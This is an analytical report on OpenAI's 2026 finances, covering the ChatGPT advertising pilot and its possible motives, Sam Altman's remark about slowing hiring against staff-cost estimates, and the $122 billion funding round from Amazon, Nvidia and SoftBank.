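His remark was less absolute than the two words journalists usually quote. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s ads pilot is getting more accessible to some advertisers* (2026) reports that Altman said he would run ads if they were "the only way to get everybody in the world access to great services", but preferred to find another business model. He had said something similar earlier, before Google dropped the name Bard for its chatbot in February 2024. B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reports that he "wouldn't say never" to ads and thought they might suit people who had no other way to use OpenAI's services.

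In March 2025, the business analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that a company serving billions of people had to sell ads, because advertisers would pay on behalf of users who wouldn't. He told Altman that OpenAI was "already late". Altman replied that he was "not opposed" but would rather charge a lot for AI agents, such as an automated software engineer. He also liked the idea of taking about 2 percent of the price when people bought something they had found through ChatGPT, as long as sellers couldn't pay for a better position.

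By mid-2025, Altman was "not totally against" ads and praised the ones on Instagram, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*. In October he told Thompson that there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, though he didn't know what it was.

### Plans to earn money from free users

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it had hired Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. She had built two advertising businesses. At Facebook she led the team that turned the News Feed into the app's main source of revenue, and at Instacart she expanded advertising to 5,500 brands, according to Analytics India Magazine. She started at OpenAI in August, and by 24 September she was looking for an advertising chief who would also oversee subscriptions and all other revenue, Heath (2025) reports. Simo's appointment is only weak evidence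 of a plan to sell ads, because her job covered all of OpenAI's applications.

The company's forecasts are better evidence. In early 2025, OpenAI planned to start earning money from free users in 2026 and expected $25 billion from them in 2029, a fifth of its forecast revenue for that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. It hadn't yet decided between ads and commissions on sales. For 2026, MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* gives a forecast of $1 billion, while The Decoder's table shows about $4 billion for a category that also includes other new products.

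The Decoder reports that by the summer of 2025, OpenAI was aiming for about $110 billion from free users between 2026 and 2030. It had originally assumed average revenue of $2 per free user in 2026, rising to $15 in 2030.

OpenAI chose 2026 as the starting year when it still expected a small cash surplus for 2026 through 2030. By the summer, its forecast for those years had worsened by about $83 billion, but the starting year had not changed. The growing cash burn therefore didn't bring the plan forward, though it may have led OpenAI to raise its targets or to favor ads over commissions. Even the earlier surplus forecast depended on revenue from free users and other new products, which OpenAI expected to bring in about $47 billion by 2029.

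### The announcement and the first terms

In the announcement of 16 January 2026, Simo wrote that OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions would not have ads. Go subscribers would see ads but could send ten times as many messages as free users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to start testing ChatGPT ads across free, Go tiers* (2026).

OpenAI planned to show ads at the bottom of an answer whenever it had a relevant product to promote. In one of its mock-ups, a reply with recipes for a Mexican dinner party comes with an ad for hot sauce. The company excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. It also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

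In the same post, OpenAI set out five principles for its ads.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising will support its mission and make AI more accessible |
| Answer independence | Ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and will be separate and clearly labeled |
| Conversation privacy | OpenAI will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data |
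| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization and delete the data used for ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads |
| Long-term value | OpenAI will not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and will put users' trust above revenue |

The pilot began on 9 February, probably before the code red had ended. In an interview recorded three days earlier, Simo said she hoped an upcoming model would end the code red (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*).

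In January, OpenAI said it would match ads to the current conversation. When the pilot started, OpenAI wrote that it also used people's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Free users could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages, but Go subscribers had to upgrade to Plus or Pro to avoid them.

OpenAI charged advertisers about $60 per thousand views. Ads on Meta's platforms usually cost $10 to $15 per thousand, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI sets early ChatGPT ad pricing at about $60 CPM*. The article also cites The Information's comparison of ChatGPT's ad price with the price of ads during live NFL games. OpenAI confirmed to the trade magazine Adweek that it asked for a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s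 push to monetize scale* reports that proposals ranged from $100,000 to $250,000. At the launch price, $200,000 bought about 3.3 million views.

Advertisers paid for views, whether or not anyone clicked, and OpenAI gave them no tracking code to show which ads led to purchases. PPC Land interprets the high minimum as a deliberate way to limit the pilot to large advertisers.

### Need for cash

Commentators and OpenAI have offered four main explanations for the decision: a need for cash, the normal economics of free products, a wish to impress investors, and wider access to AI.

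Calcalist argues that OpenAI needed far more money than subscriptions could provide and risked falling behind Google, Amazon and Meta without it. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects Altman's change of mind about advertising to leaked documents in which OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

OpenAI's long-term forecasts support this explanation. In the summer of 2025, the company expected to burn $107 billion in cash from 2026 through 2029. That forecast already included about $67 billion in revenue from free users and other new products. Without that revenue, the burn would have been roughly $160 billion, assuming OpenAI kept 80 percent of the revenue after costs. The $38 billion surplus expected in 2030 would also have disappeared, because it depended on another $60 billion from the same sources.

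The explanation is much weaker for January 2026. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times the company expected "low billions" of dollars from ads that year. $2 billion would cover about six weeks of the cash burn OpenAI then forecast for 2026.

The pilot's terms also don't look like those of a company desperate for money. If a thousand advertisers had each paid the $200,000 minimum, OpenAI would have collected $200 million, enough to last the company about four days. If OpenAI had needed money quickly, it would probably have let in smaller advertisers from the start.

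Ads could more realistically cover the cost of inference for free users, which was about $4.50 each in 2025. At the US launch price of 6 cents a view, OpenAI would have to show each free user about 75 ads a year, or one or two a week. But this assumes that it could charge that price everywhere. Marketing Brew reports that some ads cost as little as $15 per thousand views by late April, which would raise the number to 300 a year.

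### The usual way to fund a free product

Many observers thought advertising was the obvious choice for a product with hundreds of millions of nonpaying users. Oreskovic (2026) describes ChatGPT as the latest in a series of products to adopt ads, after search engines, social media and Netflix. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) argues that ads pay for universal access to the internet and that anyone who opposes them on principle also opposes broad access. The firm makes its money from technology companies, many of which sell ads, so it has reason to favor advertising.

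ChatGPT also suits advertising unusually well, because people tell a chatbot far more than they tell a search engine. Thompson pointed out to Altman that Google's ads worked because people typed what they wanted into a search box, so Google didn't need to know much else about them.

Microsoft's example supports this explanation. It was already showing ads in its Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, when Altman said he "wouldn't say never". Microsoft was highly profitable, so it can't have been showing ads because it was short of cash.

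This explanation does little to explain the timing. ChatGPT ran for more than three years without ads, and the argument for them was about as strong in 2024 as in 2026. At first, OpenAI could also hope that subscriptions would bring in enough revenue. By late 2025, it expected only 8.5 percent of weekly users to be paying in 2030, so it needed another way to earn revenue from the rest.

### A growth story for investors

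OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) describes the ads as part of an effort to diversify revenue before going public. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $60 billion at a $1 trillion valuation in late 2026 or early 2027, and that ads might increase investors' interest.

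That valuation was about 77 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Investors would accept it only if they expected enormous growth, and a new advertising business could help convince them that growth was coming before the business itself earned much. This would explain why OpenAI announced the pilot more than three weeks before it showed the first ad.

The best evidence that OpenAI used ads this way is that by April 2026 it was telling investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That shows how OpenAI presented the ad business after starting it, but its reasons for starting it may have been different. The $100 billion figure is compatible with Simo's statement in February that ads would "probably forever" provide a minority of revenue, since OpenAI's July forecast put total revenue for 2030 at $350 billion, more than three times as much.

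This explanation overlaps with the need for cash, because OpenAI paid for its losses with investors' money.

### Wider access

OpenAI says ads let more people use AI. Simo wrote that they would allow people to use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Friar defended the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, saying that OpenAI's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that she also said the company needed a strong business model to achieve this.

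In her 18 January post, Friar gave another reason for the ads, writing that people close to a decision would value relevant options "as long as they are clearly labeled and genuinely useful".

The argument about access is consistent with what Altman had said since before the Harvard talk. The choice OpenAI gave free users also supports it, because those who kept ads got more messages than those who turned them off.

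But ChatGPT was free before it had ads, and OpenAI had already introduced ChatGPT Go in 171 countries without them. In its January announcement, OpenAI didn't promise free users any specific increase in their usage limits. It also started showing ads in the US, a rich country where advertisers pay well, although that revenue could help fund free use elsewhere.

Access and money are also hard to separate, because someone had to pay to serve the free users. It is more useful to ask whether ads met the condition Altman set in 2024, that they be the only way to give everyone access.

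### What else OpenAI could have done

OpenAI had at least four alternatives to advertising. The table shows roughly what each would have required to improve OpenAI's finances by $2 billion a year, the low end of what the company reportedly expected from ads in 2026.

| Alternative | What $2 billion a year would have required | Main cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits for free users | Cutting the cost of free use by about 40 percent | Losing users to Gemini |
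| Higher subscription prices | About $3.30 more a month from each of 50 million subscribers | Losing subscribers |
| Shopping commissions | About $100 billion of purchases with a 2 percent fee | A long wait for revenue |
| More outside capital | Selling about 0.24 percent of the company each year | Smaller stakes for existing owners and more dependence on investors |

The first row uses the $4.8 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on inference for free users in 2026. The second optimistically assumes that no subscriber cancels. The last row uses the $830 billion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Calcalist cites.

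Tighter limits on free use would have reversed OpenAI's recent policy. Altman told Thompson that the success of DeepSeek's strong, free model had changed his thinking about the free tier, and that free users would get GPT-5. Google was also giving students free access to the premium version of its chatbot, so people who reached their limit in ChatGPT could switch to a competitor.

Raising prices would also have gone against OpenAI's strategy of using Go to win customers who would not pay $20 a month. An extra $3.30 would have made Go about 40 percent more expensive.

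Altman had preferred commissions, but they would have taken a long time to replace ads. The Decoder doubted that chatbots were good at sending buyers to shops. Commissions could also bias recommendations, because OpenAI would earn nothing when ChatGPT suggested a product from a seller that didn't pay. OpenAI eventually pursued both, and Friar described the free tier as "ad- and commerce-supported".

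Selling more shares was the easiest alternative for a single year, but it looks much worse over a longer period. Replacing the $110 billion that OpenAI expected from free users through 2030 would have meant selling about 13 percent of the company at the same valuation. Fortune had warned in November that OpenAI's near-constant fundraising could backfire if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI.

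OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT free and without ads in 2026 by selling a little more stock, so Altman's condition was not strictly met that year. His case is stronger over five years, because every alternative would have meant losing users or subscribers, giving up a considerable share of the company, or depending on a shopping business OpenAI had yet to build.

### Google and Anthropic

On 14 January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google earned about $265 billion a year from advertising, Goldman reports, and could afford to run Gemini at a loss. The company already showed ads with AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries at the top of its search results, and had extended those ads to 11 countries in December, according to PPC Land (2026).

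Anthropic publicly opposed ads in chatbots, and by early February 2026 it was running what Heath calls "attack ads" against OpenAI's decision. Anthropic was also burning cash, but it sold mostly to businesses and had a much smaller free audience, so it gave up little by rejecting ads and gained a way to distinguish itself from ChatGPT.

| Company | Very large free audience | Main source of money in early 2026 | Ads in its chatbot in early 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
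|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Investors and subscribers | Pilot in the US | Ads in more than 40 countries |
| Google | Yes | Profits from advertising | None | Recruiting staff for Gemini ads |
| Anthropic | No | Business customers and investors | None | No announced plans |

OpenAI, the only company with both a very large free audience and a heavy cash burn, was also the only one to put ads in its chatbot that winter. This fits the idea that cost pressure made it move first. Anthropic's decision not to sell ads suggests that burning cash is not enough to make a company sell them if it has few free users.

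Google's choice is harder to interpret. Its profits allowed it to delay ads in Gemini, but it also had a competitive reason to wait, because an ad-free Gemini could attract people who disliked ads in ChatGPT. Three companies are too few to separate these causes with any confidence.

Google now seems to be changing course. In December 2026 it was looking for an engineering director to bring ads to the Gemini app (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini*). *Google prepara anúncios no Gemini e pode usar conversas para segmentar publicidade* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the ads may draw on users' conversations. The app had passed one billion users by October, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That month Google brought ads in AI Mode, its conversational version of search, to 10 more countries and began showing them with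 follow-up questions in the US (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

Despite the job listing, Google could still drop the idea. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, sees the plan as a way to offset slower growth in Google's existing ad business. That is a financial motive, but a much milder one than OpenAI's. If Google goes ahead, one of the world's richest companies will have made the same choice as OpenAI a year or more later. Cost pressure would then be a better explanation for OpenAI going first than for its decision to sell ads at all.

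Anthropic has shown no sign of following OpenAI into advertising. Its cash flow was positive in the third quarter of 2026, so it has even less financial reason to sell ads than it did in February.

### Whether ads will shape ChatGPT

Altman made one of the best arguments against ads in chatbots. At Harvard he said that ads "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with the company's. In November 2025 he said that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly", PPC Land reports. The reasoning is that if a search engine always put the best result first, people would have less reason to click on an ad. The problem could be worse in a chatbot, because users see one answer and can't compare it with others in a list.

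This can happen without anyone falsifying an answer. If an improvement to ChatGPT reduced ad revenue, managers would have a reason to delay or weaken it, and they would also have a reason to build features that encourage shopping. OpenAI's cash burn is part of the criticism because a company under financial pressure would find these incentives harder to resist.

OpenAI replies that it keeps ads and answers technically separate. Simo told Heath that the model has no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asks about it. It then gives a neutral assessment, she said, even if the advertiser's product isn't very good. She admitted that some brands would hate this. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads.

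In 2025, OpenAI employees discussed letting companies buy favorable replies. If the separation works as Simo describes, it is a good answer to the fear that companies can do this, but outsiders can't easily check it, and OpenAI measures trust itself. The separation also doesn't address advertising's slower influence on which features the company builds.

OpenAI first sold ads by views alone, but by August 2026 most campaigns used bids for clicks or for results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore has more reason than before to want ads that change what people do. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. It has also left open putting ads in other paid tiers, as long as one paid tier remains ad-free, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article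 from DeepLearning.AI.

None of these changes violates the five principles, but they give advertisers a larger place in ChatGPT. Simo has given an assurance that ads will remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue, but this is less reassuring for free users because ads and commissions are the company's only direct income from them.

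## Altman's statement that hiring would slow

On 26 January 2026, ten days after announcing the ad pilot, OpenAI held a live-streamed town hall for developers. When asked whether AI had changed how the company hires and interviews people, Altman said OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do "so much more with fewer people", according to Gairola (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*.

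Altman ruled out a hiring freeze and said OpenAI would "hire more slowly but keep hiring". He said companies should not hire "super aggressively", then find that AI can do much of the work and that they need fewer people. Press reports of the event give no staffing target or start date, which makes the plan hard to check. They also do not quote Altman on OpenAI's own finances.

Altman's explanation also promoted OpenAI's products. Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, quotes him warning that companies slow to adopt AI would "eventually just be outcompeted by a fully AI company". OpenAI sells the tools such a company would use, so slower hiring at OpenAI would help advertise them. His reason may still be true, but the reports quote no figures to support it.

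The plan to slow hiring is a little odd after the code red eight weeks earlier, when Altman postponed advertising and other projects to free people for work on ChatGPT. A company that short of staff would normally hire faster. AI tools may have been raising each engineer's output, or OpenAI may have had too many projects.

### The evidence for a squeeze

Some journalists took the statement as a sign of financial trouble. Tangermann makes the fullest case for this reading in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, whose headline links the slowdown to a tightening "financial crunch". He cites the code red, the decision to sell ads, the data center plans of more than $1 trillion, warnings that OpenAI could run out of cash within 18 months, and stalling subscriber growth. He also quotes George Noble, a former manager at the investment firm Fidelity, who argued that each improvement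 in AI now needs exponentially more computing.

All of this describes OpenAI's general position. Tangermann gives no figure for pay and cites no document or insider connecting hiring to the budget. He quotes Altman on the danger of hiring too fast but leaves out the line about doing more with fewer people. Instead, he writes that OpenAI is slowing its hiring "as the company continues to lose billions of dollars each quarter". The article establishes only that the slowdown and the losses happened at the same time.

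Two of his supporting points are also weak. The 18-month warning was based on the assumption that OpenAI would raise no new money, and OpenAI said in February that it was on course for its best two months ever for new subscribers.

Altman's silence about money is only weak evidence that finances didn't drive the slowdown. OpenAI was trying to raise a very large sum from investors that winter, and he was speaking in public to its customers, so he would hardly have volunteered that the company couldn't afford more staff. A better test is whether slower hiring could have saved enough cash to matter.

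### What OpenAI spent on staff

OpenAI had $34 billion in costs for 2025, of which $17.2 billion went to Microsoft. The remaining $16.8 billion had to cover all pay, marketing and every other supplier. The leaked figures that Zitron published don't list pay separately, but other sources allow an estimate.

OpenAI's stock compensation came to about $6 billion. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports an average of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees. That average is about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to the Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. OpenAI's total stock compensation equaled 46.2 percent of its revenue, compared with 14.6 percent at Google and about 6 percent on average, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's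 stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

The average of $1.5 million is probably too low, because it is a year's share awards divided by OpenAI's year-end headcount. Sevilla and colleagues put the number of employees at 3,000 in mid-2025 and 4,000 in December. Dividing by the mid-year number gives about $2 million per employee.

Cash pay is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues estimate an average base salary of $310,000 from applications for H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. They add about 40 percent for benefits, which brings the total to $434,000.

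The accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary has to file give a firmer split of staff pay between cash and shares. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people and spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share awards.

| | OpenAI as a whole, 2025 (estimates) | British subsidiary, 2025 (filed accounts) |
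|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 at mid-year | 110 on average |
| Cash pay per person | $434,000, including benefits | £794,000, excluding benefits |
| Share awards per person | About $2 million | About £1.5 million |
| Share awards as part of total staff costs | About 82 percent | 65 percent |

The share award figures are close, since £1.5 million was worth about $2 million. But the British average for cash pay is slightly more than $1 million, over twice the estimate for the whole company. Cash bonuses may explain part of the gap, and a few very large pay packages can raise the average a lot in an office of 110 people.

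OpenAI paid its staff about $1.3 billion in cash in 2025 if the lower figure is typical, or about $3.1 billion if everyone earned as much as the British staff. It spent roughly $21 billion in cash that year, so cash pay was about 6 to 15 percent of the total.

### What slower hiring could save

OpenAI added about 1,000 people in the second half of 2025. Halving that pace, a reasonable estimate for a dramatic slowdown, would mean 1,000 fewer hires in 2026. If each would have cost $1 million a year in cash, OpenAI would save $1 billion, or about three weeks' worth of the $17 billion it then expected to burn that year.

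This example is generous because it assumes that all 1,000 people would have started on 1 January, when a company hires throughout the year. It also uses a level of cash pay that only the British accounts support.

| Assumption about the 1,000 hires | Cash saved in 2026 | Share of the $17 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million each, all starting on 1 January | $1 billion | 5.9 percent |
| $1 million each, starting evenly through the year | $500 million | 2.9 percent |
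| $434,000 each, all starting on 1 January | $434 million | 2.6 percent |
| $434,000 each, starting evenly through the year | $217 million | 1.3 percent |

The saving in the last row would cover less than five days. Forecasts of the 2026 cash burn soon rose to between $25 billion and $27 billion, according to *OpenAI, adding it up* by capefearadvisors. Even the $1 billion saving is only about 4 percent of that.

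Hiring fewer people would save little cash relative to what these employees earn, because much of their pay is in shares. OpenAI records share awards as an expense but pays no cash for them. Instead, each award slightly reduces existing owners' stake in the company. At the $830 billion valuation that Fortune cites, $6 billion in shares was about 0.7 percent of OpenAI. Not hiring someone on $434,000 in cash and $1.5 million in shares would reduce the operating loss by $1.9 million a year but the cash burn by only $434,000.

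Share awards can still cost a company some cash, for instance in payroll taxes or share buybacks. Employees also accept them in place of cash only while they believe the shares will be worth something. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI, its staff would probably want more of their pay in cash at a time when the company was shortest of it.

Slower hiring would reduce OpenAI's reported losses more than it would save cash. Hiring 1,000 fewer people at $1.9 million each would cut the annual operating loss by $1.9 billion, about 9 percent of the 2025 loss. For a company preparing to sell shares to the public, reducing reported losses is a more plausible financial motive than a shortage of cash.

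OpenAI's other decisions on pay don't look like cost-cutting, though. It dropped a rule that made employees wait six months before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. It also expected pay in shares to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

Computing offered much larger savings. Cutting Microsoft's 2025 charges to OpenAI by 2.5 percent would have saved as much as a year's cash pay for 1,000 people at the lower estimate. Hiring fewer researchers might also reduce computing costs, since researchers run experiments on expensive chips. But OpenAI was so short of servers in 2025 that other teams would probably have used the spare capacity.

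### Staff numbers after the statement

OpenAI kept growing in the weeks after the town hall. It went from about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 to about 4,500 by late March 2026, roughly the same pace as in the previous half-year. This doesn't prove Altman wrong, because many who joined in February and March must have accepted offers before he spoke, and both numbers are rounded.

On 21 March, less than two months after the town hall, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. The report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and OpenAI did not immediately comment (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). The plan required adding about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI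 had added between five and six a day.

The many outlets that repeated the story all relied on the Financial Times. The best independent support for it is OpenAI's office expansion. Ingham reports that in April OpenAI leased a London building with room for 544 people, when it had roughly 200 staff in the city. The Financial Times also reported new space in San Francisco, which brought OpenAI's offices there to more than a million square feet. A company doesn't usually rent that much space unless it expects to fill it, so OpenAI probably did intend to grow quickly.

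It is unclear whether hiring slowed. The Information's page listed roughly 4,500 OpenAI staff on 16 July 2026, the same number as in March, but the editors may not have updated it. The November 2025 version gave "more than 3,000" when the true number was probably closer to 4,000. If the July figure is right, OpenAI had barely grown in almost four months and needed about 21 new people a day to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

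OpenAI was still recruiting in August. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a job-listings tracker, counted 749 open positions on 21 August. That count is a poor guide to how fast the company was growing, because one advertisement can lead to several hires and some of the listings were more than two years old. OpenAI also bought several startups, which can add employees without ordinary hiring. On this evidence, the report of the plan is credible, but OpenAI may well miss the target.

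The plan to grow by 78 percent in about nine months conflicts with Altman's explanation, since he had said hiring would slow dramatically. He could reply that AI replaces some kinds of work better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, a platform for AI agents that OpenAI sells to large companies, and installing it takes people who work closely with the customer. But the Financial Times listed engineering and research among the main areas for new hires, and Altman expected AI to help most with those jobs. Either OpenAI changed its plans within two months, or Altman had described a general expectation rather than a budget. If staff numbers did stay flat until July, hiring may have slowed after all, but later than his remark suggested.

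The squeeze explanation has a similar problem, because a company cutting back on staff to save cash would not plan to hire another 3,500 people. Those hires would cost about $1.5 billion a year in cash at the lower estimate of pay, and about $3.7 billion at British pay levels.

A squeeze could still explain the caution if OpenAI's situation had changed by then. The company may have been careful about hiring in January, while funding talks were still open, and relaxed once it had secured the money. It closed a $122 billion round in March, capefearadvisors reports. The dates fit, but nobody has produced a document or source that connects the hiring plans to the round. The small savings also count against this explanation, because delaying 1,000 hires for the two months until the round closed would have saved at most about $170 million, less than four days of the cash burn then forecast.

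## How investors covered the gap in 2026

Investors supplied almost all the cash that OpenAI burned in 2026. SoftBank made a large payment three weeks before OpenAI announced the ad pilot, and OpenAI closed the biggest funding round in its history at the end of March.

### SoftBank's December payment

In March 2025, SoftBank promised to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, partly from co-investors. It completed that commitment on 26 December 2025 by paying OpenAI $22.5 billion, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The payment brought SoftBank's stake to about 11 percent.

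This payment probably made up most of OpenAI's cash at the end of the year. The audited accounts imply a balance of about $25 billion. Without SoftBank's money, the company would have had about $2.5 billion, less than three months of cash burn at the late-2025 rate. If The Decoder's estimate of $40 billion is right, it would have had $17.5 billion without the payment.

OpenAI may therefore have had only a few billion dollars in cash on 1 December, when Altman postponed the work on advertising. If so, he could wait because he expected SoftBank's money. That money had arrived by 16 January, when OpenAI announced its ads, so the company had much more cash than a month earlier.

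### Who invested $122 billion

On 27 February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion, valuing OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, GeekWire reports. Other investors had added about $12 billion by the time the round closed. The widely reported $852 billion valuation includes the full $122 billion raised.

| Investor | Amount ($ billion) | When the money was due | What it sells to OpenAI |
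|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50 | $15 billion on 31 March, $35 billion on conditions | Cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | 30 | Three installments | Chips |
| SoftBank | 30 | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October | Data center capacity, through SB Energy |
| Others, including Microsoft | About 12 | Probably at closing | Cloud computing (Microsoft) |

The SoftBank dates come from SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia's installments are less certain, because Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) describes terms the companies were still negotiating. The smaller investors included a16z, the private equity firm TPG and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, according to Converge Digest. Individuals put in more than $3 billion through their banks, Fintech News reports. OpenAI also raised its credit line to about $4.7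 billion and left it undrawn.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Nvidia and SoftBank "each put in $30 billion", but SoftBank had paid only the first $10 billion of its share by then. If Nvidia also paid a third up front and the smaller investors paid in full, OpenAI received about $47 billion at or near the closing. Another $40 billion was due in later installments.

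The remaining $35 billion was the least certain part. Under the agreement in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon could buy these shares at any time, but it had to buy them only if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the US. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

Amazon blacked out the milestones in its filing. The Information had reported that one was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. That report may still be correct, although GeekWire cites as evidence against it Altman's remark to CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, whereas the reported clause would have released money at that point.

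Amazon paid for its $50 billion investment in OpenAI sooner than it might have. It invested the first $15 billion in the first quarter, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Drecksler (2026) reports in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon then paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in the following weeks. Drecksler assumes that OpenAI had met a milestone. But a milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, and Amazon spread its purchases over two quarters, so it may have chosen to pay without being obliged to.

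SoftBank borrowed the money for its share of the investment. It took a $10 billion loan for the first installment (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another on 1 July for the second (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). Both loans came from a $40 billion facility (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank plans to replace them over time, partly by drawing on its existing assets. As with the data centers, OpenAI benefited from the borrowing, but its partner owes the debt.

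### What money from suppliers is worth

Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion, about two-thirds of the round. People call such deals circular because some of the money returns to the investor as payment for chips or computing. OpenAI agreed to enlarge its $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon announced that OpenAI will also use 2 gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon's $35 billion commitment would have ended if a related collaboration agreement between the companies had ended before Amazon paid the money.

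OpenAI still received cash from Amazon's share purchase, which it could spend on salaries or other suppliers, whereas it could use its Microsoft computing credits only at Microsoft. Amazon's $50 billion also arrived within about four months, while the additional cloud purchases average $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's investment could pay for four years of those purchases, after which OpenAI would have to find the other $50 billion elsewhere.

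OpenAI's forecasts of cash burn already include what it pays for computing, so the suppliers' money should not be subtracted from the round, even though it flows back to them. Subtracting it would count the same bills twice. The exception is any purchase that OpenAI agreed to only to win the investment. If the February forecast left out the whole Amazon expansion, the missing bills would come to about $23 billion by the end of 2027 at the average pace. The actual total would probably be lower, because such payments usually start low.

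Circular deals are more misleading as evidence of OpenAI's value. A supplier that invests in OpenAI can accept a high share price because it also gains a customer. Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in only about a tenth of the round.

### The round compared with the cash burn

This table shows how much of OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2026 and 2027 the round could cover, not counting the cash OpenAI already had.

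| Money from the round | Summer 2025 forecast ($52 billion) | February 2026 forecast ($82 billion) | December 2026 forecast ($85 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $47 billion near the closing | 90 percent | 57 percent | 55 percent |
| About $87 billion, with later installments | 167 percent | 106 percent | 102 percent |
| All $122 billion | 235 percent | 149 percent | 144 percent |

OpenAI could have narrowly covered both years even without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. The full round would also have covered the February forecast plus the extra $23 billion for Amazon.

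OpenAI planned for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, about 2 percent of the round and a quarter of a single SoftBank installment. In February, OpenAI expected to burn ten times that much cash during the year, a forecast that already counted new business lines.

### Whether the ads were meant for investors

OpenAI was very probably already negotiating the round when it announced the ad pilot. In December 2025 it was seeking a valuation of $830 billion. When the round closed, Bloomberg wrote that most of the financing had been "in the works for months". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on 27 February that he and Altman had been talking "for a while". He also said that Amazon had included the partnership in its projections when it announced its capital spending for the year. SoftBank's board approved its investment on 20 February, five weeks after the advertising announcement.

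The new investors bought about 14 percent of OpenAI. If the prospect of advertising had made them willing to pay 2 percent more for that stake, the company would have received about $2.4 billion more, almost as much as it planned to earn from ads in all of 2026. Persuading investors was therefore a stronger financial reason to announce ads in January than the ad revenue expected that year.

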